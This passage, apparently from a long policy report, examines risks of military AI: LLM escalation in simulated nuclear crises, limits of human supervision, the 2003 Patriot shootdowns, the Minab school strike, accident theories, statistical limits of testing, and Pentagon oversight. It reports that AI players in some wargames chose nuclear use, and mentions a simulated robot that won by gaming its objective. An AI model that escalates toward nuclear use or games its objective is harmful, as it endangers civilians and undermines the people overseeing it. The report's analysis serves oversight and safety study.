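A small risk per decision can thus add up to a large one over a crisis. This accumulation explains only part of the difference, and the rest may come from the scenarios, the models or pressure from an opponent who responds.

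Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so even an army with a copy of its enemy's model could not be sure what the model would recommend in a given crisis.

### What a simulated crisis can show

Payne's result may depend heavily on how he set up the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

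League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move, whereas Payne's had to pick from a menu, so the researchers don't know which difference mattered. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie had blamed the text that models are trained on, in which arguments for coercion are common and examples of de-escalation are scarce. Other simulations have been less violent. In those described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

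Simulated crises can reveal how a conflict could end in disaster in ways that planners had overlooked. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Researchers can also use simulations to learn what changes an outcome by varying one factor at a time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that randomly varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI.

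A simulation can't show how likely a real war is. Running the same game more times gives a more precise figure for that model in that game, but researchers have no real nuclear war between great powers to compare it with. Payne's 95% figure therefore doesn't estimate what would happen if governments took advice from these models.

### Slow authorisation and restricted fire

The main objection to the flash-war argument is that armies don't normally let machines decide when to start fighting. Political leaders authorise a military operation, commanders set the rules for using force, and officers can switch automated weapons off or confine them to a small area. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues.

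Lewis (2018) made a broader version of this objection in *AI and Autonomy in War*, written for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military. He examined common fears that AI would destroy the world, and that autonomous weapons are unlawful, would leave nobody accountable and could not tell civilians from fighters. He judged the risk to be low because these fears either depended on technology that did not exist or left out the larger process through which armies use force. He thought militaries were more likely to overlook practical problems, such as inadequate testing.

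Lewis's point about process applies to flash wars too, but the fears he assessed did not include escalation between opposing machines. His judgement about the technology is also eight years old.

Slow authorisation is most effective at preventing the first deliberate attack. Once commanders have approved automatic fire for an area and a period of time, the machines can exchange many shots without further approval. Defensive weapons are the most likely to have such approval, because incoming missiles leave no time to consult a commander. Commanders can restrict these weapons, but a restriction that leads to the loss of a ship will be hard to keep. Players in RAND's wargame also gave machines more autonomy when they wanted to look determined.

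The threat of nuclear retaliation gives leaders another reason to hold back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine speed and accidents among the risks, but argues that stability fundamentally depends on second-strike capabilities, each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If both sides are sure of that ability, neither gains much by striking first. A clash between drones is then less likely to end in nuclear war, though the clash itself could still happen. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons leads researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats.

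A brief clash between automated systems is more plausible than a war fought entirely by machines. Automatic weapons on a tense border might exchange fire for a few minutes and kill dozens of people. The two governments would then have to decide what to do next with incomplete records, and neither would be sure whether the other had meant to attack. The slow authorisation process would work as designed, but leaders would be using it in a crisis that their weapons had started.

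In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received five consecutive warnings of incoming American missiles. He reported them as a false alarm, though he could not be certain. The satellites' computing system had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile engines. Scientific American presents his decision as a case for human judgement, and it shows that one person can stop a machine's error from spreading. But Petrov had minutes to think, and he would have had no decision to make if the warning system had been able to order a response within seconds.

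## Why human supervisors may not stop a failure in time

Petrov caught a false alarm before anyone had fired, but a person supervising a fleet of autonomous weapons may learn of a fault only when one of them hits the wrong target. The supervisor can then only limit further mistakes.

### The damage done before anyone can act

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do, once it has begun to fail, before a person can correct it. This depends on what the weapon carries, what it aims at, how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes. Identical machines probably share any flaw, so Scharre argued that an army should add up the damage potential of every machine of that type in operation at one time. The measure leaves out the likelihood of failure, which also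 determines the risk.

Scharre's report gives the factors in words, but multiplying some of them produces a rough estimate:

Expected wrong engagements = machines with the flaw × engagements per machine per hour × share of engagements that are wrong × hours until recall

Suppose a software update gives 200 machines the same flaw. Each machine engages one target every ten minutes, 5% of the engagements are wrong, and recalling the machines takes 30 minutes:

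200 × 6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 30 wrong engagements

A single machine with the same flaw would make an average of 0.15 wrong engagements before recall, which means about a 14% chance of at least one. Each safeguard below changes only one factor.

| Safeguard | Factor it reduces | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 |
| Only 50 machines run the same software at once | Machines with the flaw | 7.5 |
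| Each machine carries one munition | Engagements per machine | 10 |
| A different kind of sensor must confirm the target, which cuts errors to 1% | Share that are wrong | 6 |
| Recall takes five minutes | Time until recall | 5 |
| Each machine carries a smaller warhead | Harm per wrong engagement | 30, each less harmful |

The time until recall is the hardest factor to predict, because it includes the time people need to notice that something is wrong. Suppose tests had led commanders to expect errors in 2% of engagements. The fleet engages 20 targets a minute, so after five minutes a supervisor would see about five errors instead of two. A fleet performing as tested would produce five or more errors in that time about once in 20 tries, so she might reasonably wait. After ten minutes she would see about ten errors instead of four, and a fleet performing as tested would produce that many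 less than 1% of the time. By then ten strikes have gone wrong, and she has not yet sent the recall order. This example also assumes that she learns at once which strikes were wrong, which she often won't.

Scharre's preferred safeguard is to make the weapon wait for a person's approval before each engagement. The person may still approve the first mistake, but can stop the weapon before it makes many more. That works only if the person has enough time and information. Scharre describes handing the wheel to an inattentive driver at highway speed in dense traffic as "merely the illusion of control". Approval can also fail when too many requests arrive at once, as they did for Waymo's remote staff.

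### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. In March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, was flying straight at them. The system sent the object a coded radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew launched a missile. In a statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, a minister gave the misidentification as the immediate cause but said that no single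 cause was to blame.

Engineers had programmed the Patriot's computer with broad criteria meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado matched these criteria as it descended toward the airfield. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

FlightGlobal reported that the Tornado did not answer the query because its identification equipment had failed and nobody had detected the fault. The computer used the missing reply as one of the features for classifying an object as hostile, and the same missing reply looked to the crew like separate confirmation.

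The firing rules allowed the crew to shoot in self-defence, and the inquiry found that they had complied. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists those rules among the contributory factors, together with the crew's training and the routing of aircraft. The operators were newly trained. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the battery was working alone, without the wider picture of the airspace that other units might have given it. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from other units.)

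The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry quoted in political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024). Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile and destroyed the battery without killing anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Several Patriot radars close together had followed the same aircraft, and their overlapping pulses produced a false ballistic missile track.

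Ding notes that these three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That figure includes the F-16 incident, in which the battery was attacked, but even two friendly aircraft in 12 engagements is a very high rate.

The Patriot's failures are good evidence about human supervision, but they do not show how often learned software makes mistakes, because the system used classification rules its engineers had written by hand rather than modern machine learning. A person had the final decision on the Tornado and still fired, because nearly everything he could check came from the system that had made the mistake. A crew supervising a learned classifier would also have no list of its criteria to compare with what they saw, because nobody could give them one.

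### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may act on a false alarm, or miss a problem because no alarm went off.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a version of ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions given to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half.

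The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But it shows that trained people can miss errors even with the full case in front of them, and the Patriot crew had far less information.

A supervisor's usefulness depends on whether she has information of her own. The detector in the earlier example raises 1,094 alarms in a place where targets are rare, and only 95 of them are right. Suppose the supervisor has a separate camera and uses it to approve 90% of the real targets and 5% of the other objects the detector flags. She then approves about 86 real targets and 50 other objects, which raises the share of approved strikes that are right from 9% to 63%. If her screen shows only the detector's label and score, she cannot tell the right alarms from the wrong ones. She can either approve them all, which leaves 91% of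 the strikes wrong, or refuse them all, which makes the weapon useless.

The 63% also assumes that she and the detector make their mistakes independently. If smoke obscures both cameras, her approval is worth less.

Supervisors also lose skills that they no longer practise. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The drop took only a few months, though the study was observational and something else may have changed between the two periods.

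Handing control back to a person at a difficult moment can be dangerous. Scharre describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Its airspeed sensors froze, and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots recognised the sensor fault within 11 seconds. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and to automated functions that the pilots could not see clearly.

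### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Maven, the Pentagon platform described earlier, had helped people choose targets, but people made the decisions and no autonomous weapon was involved.

The strike on the Iranian school killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though there is no final count. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible, and no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes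 in Iran strikes*, the mission also concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, so a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound does not explain the strike. The US government rejected the findings and has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Why planners chose the building is less certain. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. In October, officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By 22 November, the US government had not given an official cause.

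Most public information about the investigation comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. They told the Los Angeles Times that a military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the site had a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst reportedly recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

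The officials also said that planners were in a hurry because the US planned to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, denied that it was responsible for finding errors in the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

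The officials said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one as a result. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

These accounts don't entirely agree. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times report that planners used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019 and should have shown the changes that were visible in 2018. According to The Straits Times, the UN mission reported that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. That explanation differs from the one about an old database entry, though both could be true.

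If the officials are right about the database, the strike shows how multiple human checks can fail together. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help review a target. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing an outdated entry. The error gets past all five 1 time in 32 if they use independent information, but it may get past them half the time if they all rely on the same entry and the same old picture.

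The people who knew the school was full of children were in Minab. At about 10 a.m., school staff began calling parents to collect their children, a resident told Amnesty International (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45.

### Three explanations of military accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. The two also require opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires a central authority that can act at once, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the equipment and are free to use their judgement.

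In 1979, American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after someone inserted a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 also fits the theory, because each Patriot radar could work properly alone.

High-reliability theory draws on organisations that run dangerous equipment for years with few accidents, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Its proponents attribute these organisations' safety to constant training, close study of small failures and a willingness to let the most experienced person decide, regardless of rank. On this view, the crew of a well-run battery might have questioned the symbol on its radar.

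Ding argues that both theories start too late, because they mainly cover what happens after a system enters service. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors build the system and operators try it near the end. By then, changes are expensive. Operators may get confusing displays, dangerous uses may go unnoticed, and contractors may leave known faults in place.

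The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found in 2005 that the Patriot missile system's identification equipment had performed poorly in exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Testing had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but operators were not trained for this. An accident in 1991 is an even clearer example of a known problem left unresolved. A timing error that grew while a Patriot's computer ran caused it to miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

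Ding disputes the idea that experienced crews can work around bad equipment. The commander of the destroyer *John S. McCain* got used to running its navigation system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards. In 2017 the ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died.

A positive example is the software the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked with users from early on, and when the surge in flights overloaded the software, they made several repairs within 12 hours.

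Ding's argument explains known faults better than the two older theories do, but it is weaker as a general account of accidents. It rests on four main cases, and the successful one covers a 17-day operation in which a failure would have been much less deadly than a wrongly fired missile. Ding doesn't count how many waterfall projects ran for years without an accident, so his cases are not enough to estimate how much the waterfall process raises the risk. He also accepts that frequent updates may not suit nuclear command systems.

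The choice of theory affects what an army should do. If Perrow is right, it should avoid building some weapons or keep their parts loosely coupled. If high-reliability theory is right, it should spend money on crews. If Ding is right, it should involve those crews in the design before the requirements are fixed. None of the three supports the common practice of blaming the operator and changing nothing else.

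### Errors that automation prevents

Removing automation would not eliminate errors. Scharre notes that autopilots have made flying safer and that, when he wrote, human drivers killed more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. Soldiers also misidentify targets, and some deliberately commit atrocities. Scharre concludes that an automated system may well perform better than a person under normal conditions, though it may fail badly outside them.

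The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, although its Aegis combat system had supplied correct data. The aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. Aegis displayed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer, had argued for an indicator for this, but the designers left it out. In this case, a little more automation might have saved the airliner.

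After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some. If the reports about the database are right, the function would have caught the error at Minab only with access to newer images or to the separate system where the analyst had recorded the changes seven years earlier.

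## What testing can and cannot show before use

Palantir added its new check to Maven only after the strike on the school. Testers try to find faults before a system enters use, but passing every test is weaker evidence against rare failures than people tend to assume.

### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a drone fails in a share p of its missions, and the outcome of one mission does not affect the next. The chance that it completes n test missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

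(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p = about 3 ÷ n

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

| Test missions, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
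| 20 | 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

After 300 clean missions, testers can claim only that the drone fails less than 1% of the time. An army that flies 10,000 missions with it could still see about 100 failures. The drone may be much more reliable, but 300 missions aren't enough to show it. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 missions has a 74% chance of passing all 300. A single failure in testing also raises the failure rate that testers can rule out, and they would then need about 470 missions in total to get it back down to 1%.

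The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap one-way attack drones through competitions, shows roughly how many drones testers work with. Alaska Native News reported in *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* that each company brought 20 drones to a qualifying round in 2026 and had to bring 120 to the next. If all 120 had completed one mission each, the upper bound on the failure rate of that company's drone would have been 2.5%, or 250 failures in every 10,000 missions. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. At the programme's starting price of $5,000 each, testing one model 30,000 times would cost $150 million if every test destroyed a drone.

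### When the trials don't match the field

The 3/n rule assumes that the test missions are independent, that they resemble the missions the drone will fly in service, and that the software stays the same.

Missions flown together are often not independent. Suppose testers fly 30 missions a day for ten days, and the weather, ground and target vehicles stay the same within each day. In the extreme case, all 30 missions on a given day succeed or fail together. The 300 missions then provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%.

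Changed conditions weaken the result even if the missions are independent. If 297 of the missions took place in snow and three in mud, the clean record supports a failure rate below 1% for that mixture. For mud alone, it supports only a failure rate below 63%, because a drone that failed 63% of the time in mud would still have a 5% chance of passing all three missions there.

Retraining produces a different controller. Suppose a team releases a new version every day and flies 300 clean missions with each. After 100 days it has flown 30,000 clean missions, but the bound on the failure rate of the version in use is still 1%. The team could argue that the older missions count too because each update changed little, but it would need evidence for this, since a small change to a network's weights can alter its outputs in situations that nobody tested.

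An enemy who finds the condition in which the software does worst can create it on purpose. If a certain paint pattern always hides a vehicle from the software and none of the test vehicles had it, the software could pass 30,000 test missions and then miss every vehicle with that pattern.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in service. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the argument is the weak part for agentic AI, meaning software that pursues goals over many steps with tools and memory. They excluded classical machine learning, so their findings don't automatically apply to a drone's target recogniser. But the mud example has the same structure,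 because the 297 missions in snow are sound evidence that was wrongly applied to mud.

Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims, such as one about a single clearly bounded mission, and stating the conditions under which test evidence expires. For the drone, the evidence might expire when the snow melts or when developers retrain the network.

### Driverless cars since 2016

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with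 the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

The fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles, but 127 million was still too few to compare deaths. Even if no one had died in a crash involving the cars, the upper bound on their death rate would have been about 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

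These figures come from the company itself, cover only the places where it operates, and combine many versions of its software, but they are much better evidence than anyone had in 2016. Waymo could collect so much of it because its cars were already carrying passengers, and most trips ended safely even if the software learned nothing new. An army has no peacetime use for an autonomous weapon that would produce 127 million miles of comparable experience.

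The mileage also failed to reveal the backlog of requests for help that stopped Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout three months later.

### Searching for rare failures

Since random trials seldom produce rare failures, testers also look for them deliberately, mostly in simulators.

Testers can begin by listing the factors that might matter. Five kinds of ground, five kinds of weather, four light levels, six viewing angles and four degrees of camouflage make 2,400 combinations. Getting 300 failure-free trials in each would take 720,000 trials. Testers can often include every pair of values, such as fog with a steep angle, in a few dozen trials, because one trial covers several pairs. But they may then miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine, and no such plan covers a factor left off the list.

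Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure happens by making its suspected cause common in the simulator, then adjusting the result to match how often that cause occurs in real use. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is toward a low sun, and the drone's software fails in half of those approaches and never otherwise. The failure rate is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05%. Testers who run 1,000 ordinary simulated approaches have a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

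If they suspect the sun, they can put it low in half of the runs. About 500 of 1,000 runs then have glare, and about 250 fail. Because glare is much rarer in the field than in the simulator, each failure counts only as:

0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002

The estimate is therefore:

250 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

This matches the true rate. Because of random variation, 95% of such estimates would fall between about 0.045% and 0.055%, and ordinary simulation would need about 670,000 runs for the same precision. In general, if p(x) is the probability of scenario x in the field and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, each simulated failure in that scenario counts as p(x) ÷ q(x) failures.

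An inaccurate simulator distorts both parts of the calculation. Suppose the simulated glare is milder than real glare, so the software fails in only 5% of the glare runs. The testers would count about 25 failures and estimate a rate of 0.005%, which is ten times too low. Suppose also that approaches toward a low sun are ten times as common in the war zone as the testers assumed. The true rate is then 0.5%, and their estimate is 100 times too low. More simulator runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct either error.

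A small number of real flights can show that a simulated failure rate is wrong. If the software fails in 10 of 20 real approaches toward a low sun, for example, the testers know that a simulated rate of 5% is too low. Finding an error in the assumed frequency of such approaches requires data on how often the drone will face the sun, which depends on where the enemy is and when the army attacks.

Adaptive stress testing helps when testers don't know which conditions might cause a failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to find the most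 likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure.

Suppose a drone could crash after three independent disturbances that each have a 1 in 100 chance, or after a single gust that has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The three disturbances together have a probability of one in a million, so the gust is 100 times as likely. A program that searches for the most likely failure should therefore report the gust, and engineers would want to fix the drone's vulnerability to it first. The search does not estimate the total failure rate, and if it finds nothing, it may have missed a failure.

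In adversarial testing, people or a program search for anything that makes the system fail, however unlikely it is. One such program taught a simulated robot to beat an opponent by lying down. This approach suits weapons better than a search for likely accidents, because an enemy will also be looking for ways to make them fail. The testers may still miss some of these, because they may be less inventive than the enemy or have less time.

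### Machines that have only passed alone

A drone that passes every test by itself may fail in a group because of something the group shares, such as a radio channel. Suppose each drone's messages take up 4% of the channel. A test with 20 drones would still leave a fifth of the channel free, but 40 drones would need 160% of it, so messages would start to arrive late even though no individual drone had changed.

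A flight by 40 drones together counts as one trial of the group, not 40. To support a claim that the group's failure rate is below 1%, an army would have to fly the whole group 300 times, or 12,000 individual flights. Those trials would cover only that group, and an army that buys one type of drone from each of ten companies can combine two or more types in 1,013 ways.

Richard and colleagues note that AI agents for command staffs may each produce a valid answer, but the answers may conflict when someone combines them. They also note that it is hard to attribute a failure of the whole system to any one part.

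### How the Pentagon tests

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten officials who answered GAO's survey said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

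The six teams that had found risks may have been the most careful, since a team that never looks for risks won't report any. The answers about monitoring are more worrying because test results become less useful as conditions and software change, and an army that doesn't monitor its systems may not notice. Ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are among the other 290 or so. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

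The office that helps projects apply the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

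In an earlier report, from December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's general testing policies were not fully consistent with good practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a product develops. Ding makes a similar complaint about waterfall projects.

The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to check test results independently. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons and report on the results. The armed services carry out most of the tests, and the office reviews their plans and conclusions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and said the reorganisation would save over $300 million a year by removing redundant work. The cut did not abolish any tests, but it left fewer people outside the weapons programmes to judge whether the testing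 was sufficient.

A further difficulty is that the usual measure of progress was designed mainly for hardware. Technology readiness levels run from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system that has proved itself in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that AI software could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose additional criteria, including the quality of the data and the training of the operators. They also think a system may need thousands of simulated missions before anyone has good reason to trust it. (Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons.)

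### Judging weapons by exercises and combat

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a different approach, Project Agincourt, which is to combine the military's drone efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In a letter of 19 October described by MeriTalk, project leaders Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a later memo called for the command to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

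Combat tests a system under real conditions against a real enemy, and the army can learn more from it than from any simulator about how an opponent will respond. However, the system may be used only a few times, and the results come from the last battle. An opponent who has lost vehicles to a drone will study it and change how he hides the rest.

The results can also be misleading because hits are easier to count than mistakes. Suppose two drones each encounter 100 objects. One hits 80 armoured vehicles and 20 civilian trucks, while the other hits 75 armoured vehicles and holds fire 25 times. A competition that counts only hits on armoured vehicles would favour the first. Organisers could correct this by placing harmless objects on the range and subtracting points for each one a drone attacks. In combat, commanders may never learn what a drone destroyed, and any mistakes they do discover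 may already have killed people.

West and Strasiser also want each regional commander to choose a different mix of systems, since the Pacific and Europe require different equipment. That is sensible for fighting, but it increases the number of mixes to test.

### What failed off California and in the Mojave

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy tested autonomous boats off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, flew over the deck and landed in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats, according to a Reuters investigation carried in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain went into the water and was rescued.

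A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. The Navy and the boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation rests mainly on one unnamed source. If it is right, the faults lay in the connection between different companies' products, and testing each product separately is least informative about that connection. The Navy has continued with other vessels. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that a medium-sized drone boat was on its first deployment in October 2026.

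The US Army held a much larger trial in the Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies and concepts against an American regiment that played the enemy. A British officer said the regiment's freedom to act made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation.

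Heat caused many of the failures. Air temperatures reached about 43°C, according to accounts based on The Wall Street Journal, though Hürriyet Daily News gives a peak of 50.5°C. Soldiers had to land an overheated drone made by the defence company Anduril. Starlink satellite terminals also overheated and carried less data, so soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water, according to Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026).

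Other drones lost contact with their operators behind ridges. Moskovsky Komsomolets, a Russian newspaper relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that soldiers flew drones for half their maximum flight time to avoid running out of power and losing them. Some drones also flew shorter distances than their makers advertised, which Fakti.bg, also relaying the *Journal*, attributes to wind, terrain, interference and airspace limits.

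| Trial | What went wrong | Reported kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, 2025 | One boat stalled and another hit it | Software, links between systems and human error |
| Navy, 2025 | A boat under tow accelerated | Software, links between systems and human error |
| Army, 2026 | Drones and Starlink terminals overheated | Heat |
| Army, 2026 | Batteries drained quickly | Heat and power |
| Army, 2026 | Drones lost contact behind ridges | Radio |
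| Army, 2026 | One drone malfunctioned early on | Not reported |

None of the causes described in the reports is a failure of the learned software, though Moskovsky Komsomolets mentions unspecified problems with AI. The lack of a described failure doesn't show that the software worked well, because Sky News Arabia reports that the soldiers flew the drones only for limited periods and did not fully use their autonomy or AI tools.

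Short exercises are also much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a drone overheats on 20% of its flights in the desert, ten flights have an 89% chance of revealing the problem. If its software mistakes a truck for a target on one flight in 1,000, ten flights have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Once engineers improve the batteries, the drones will fly longer and examine more objects, so a false positive will be more likely on each flight.

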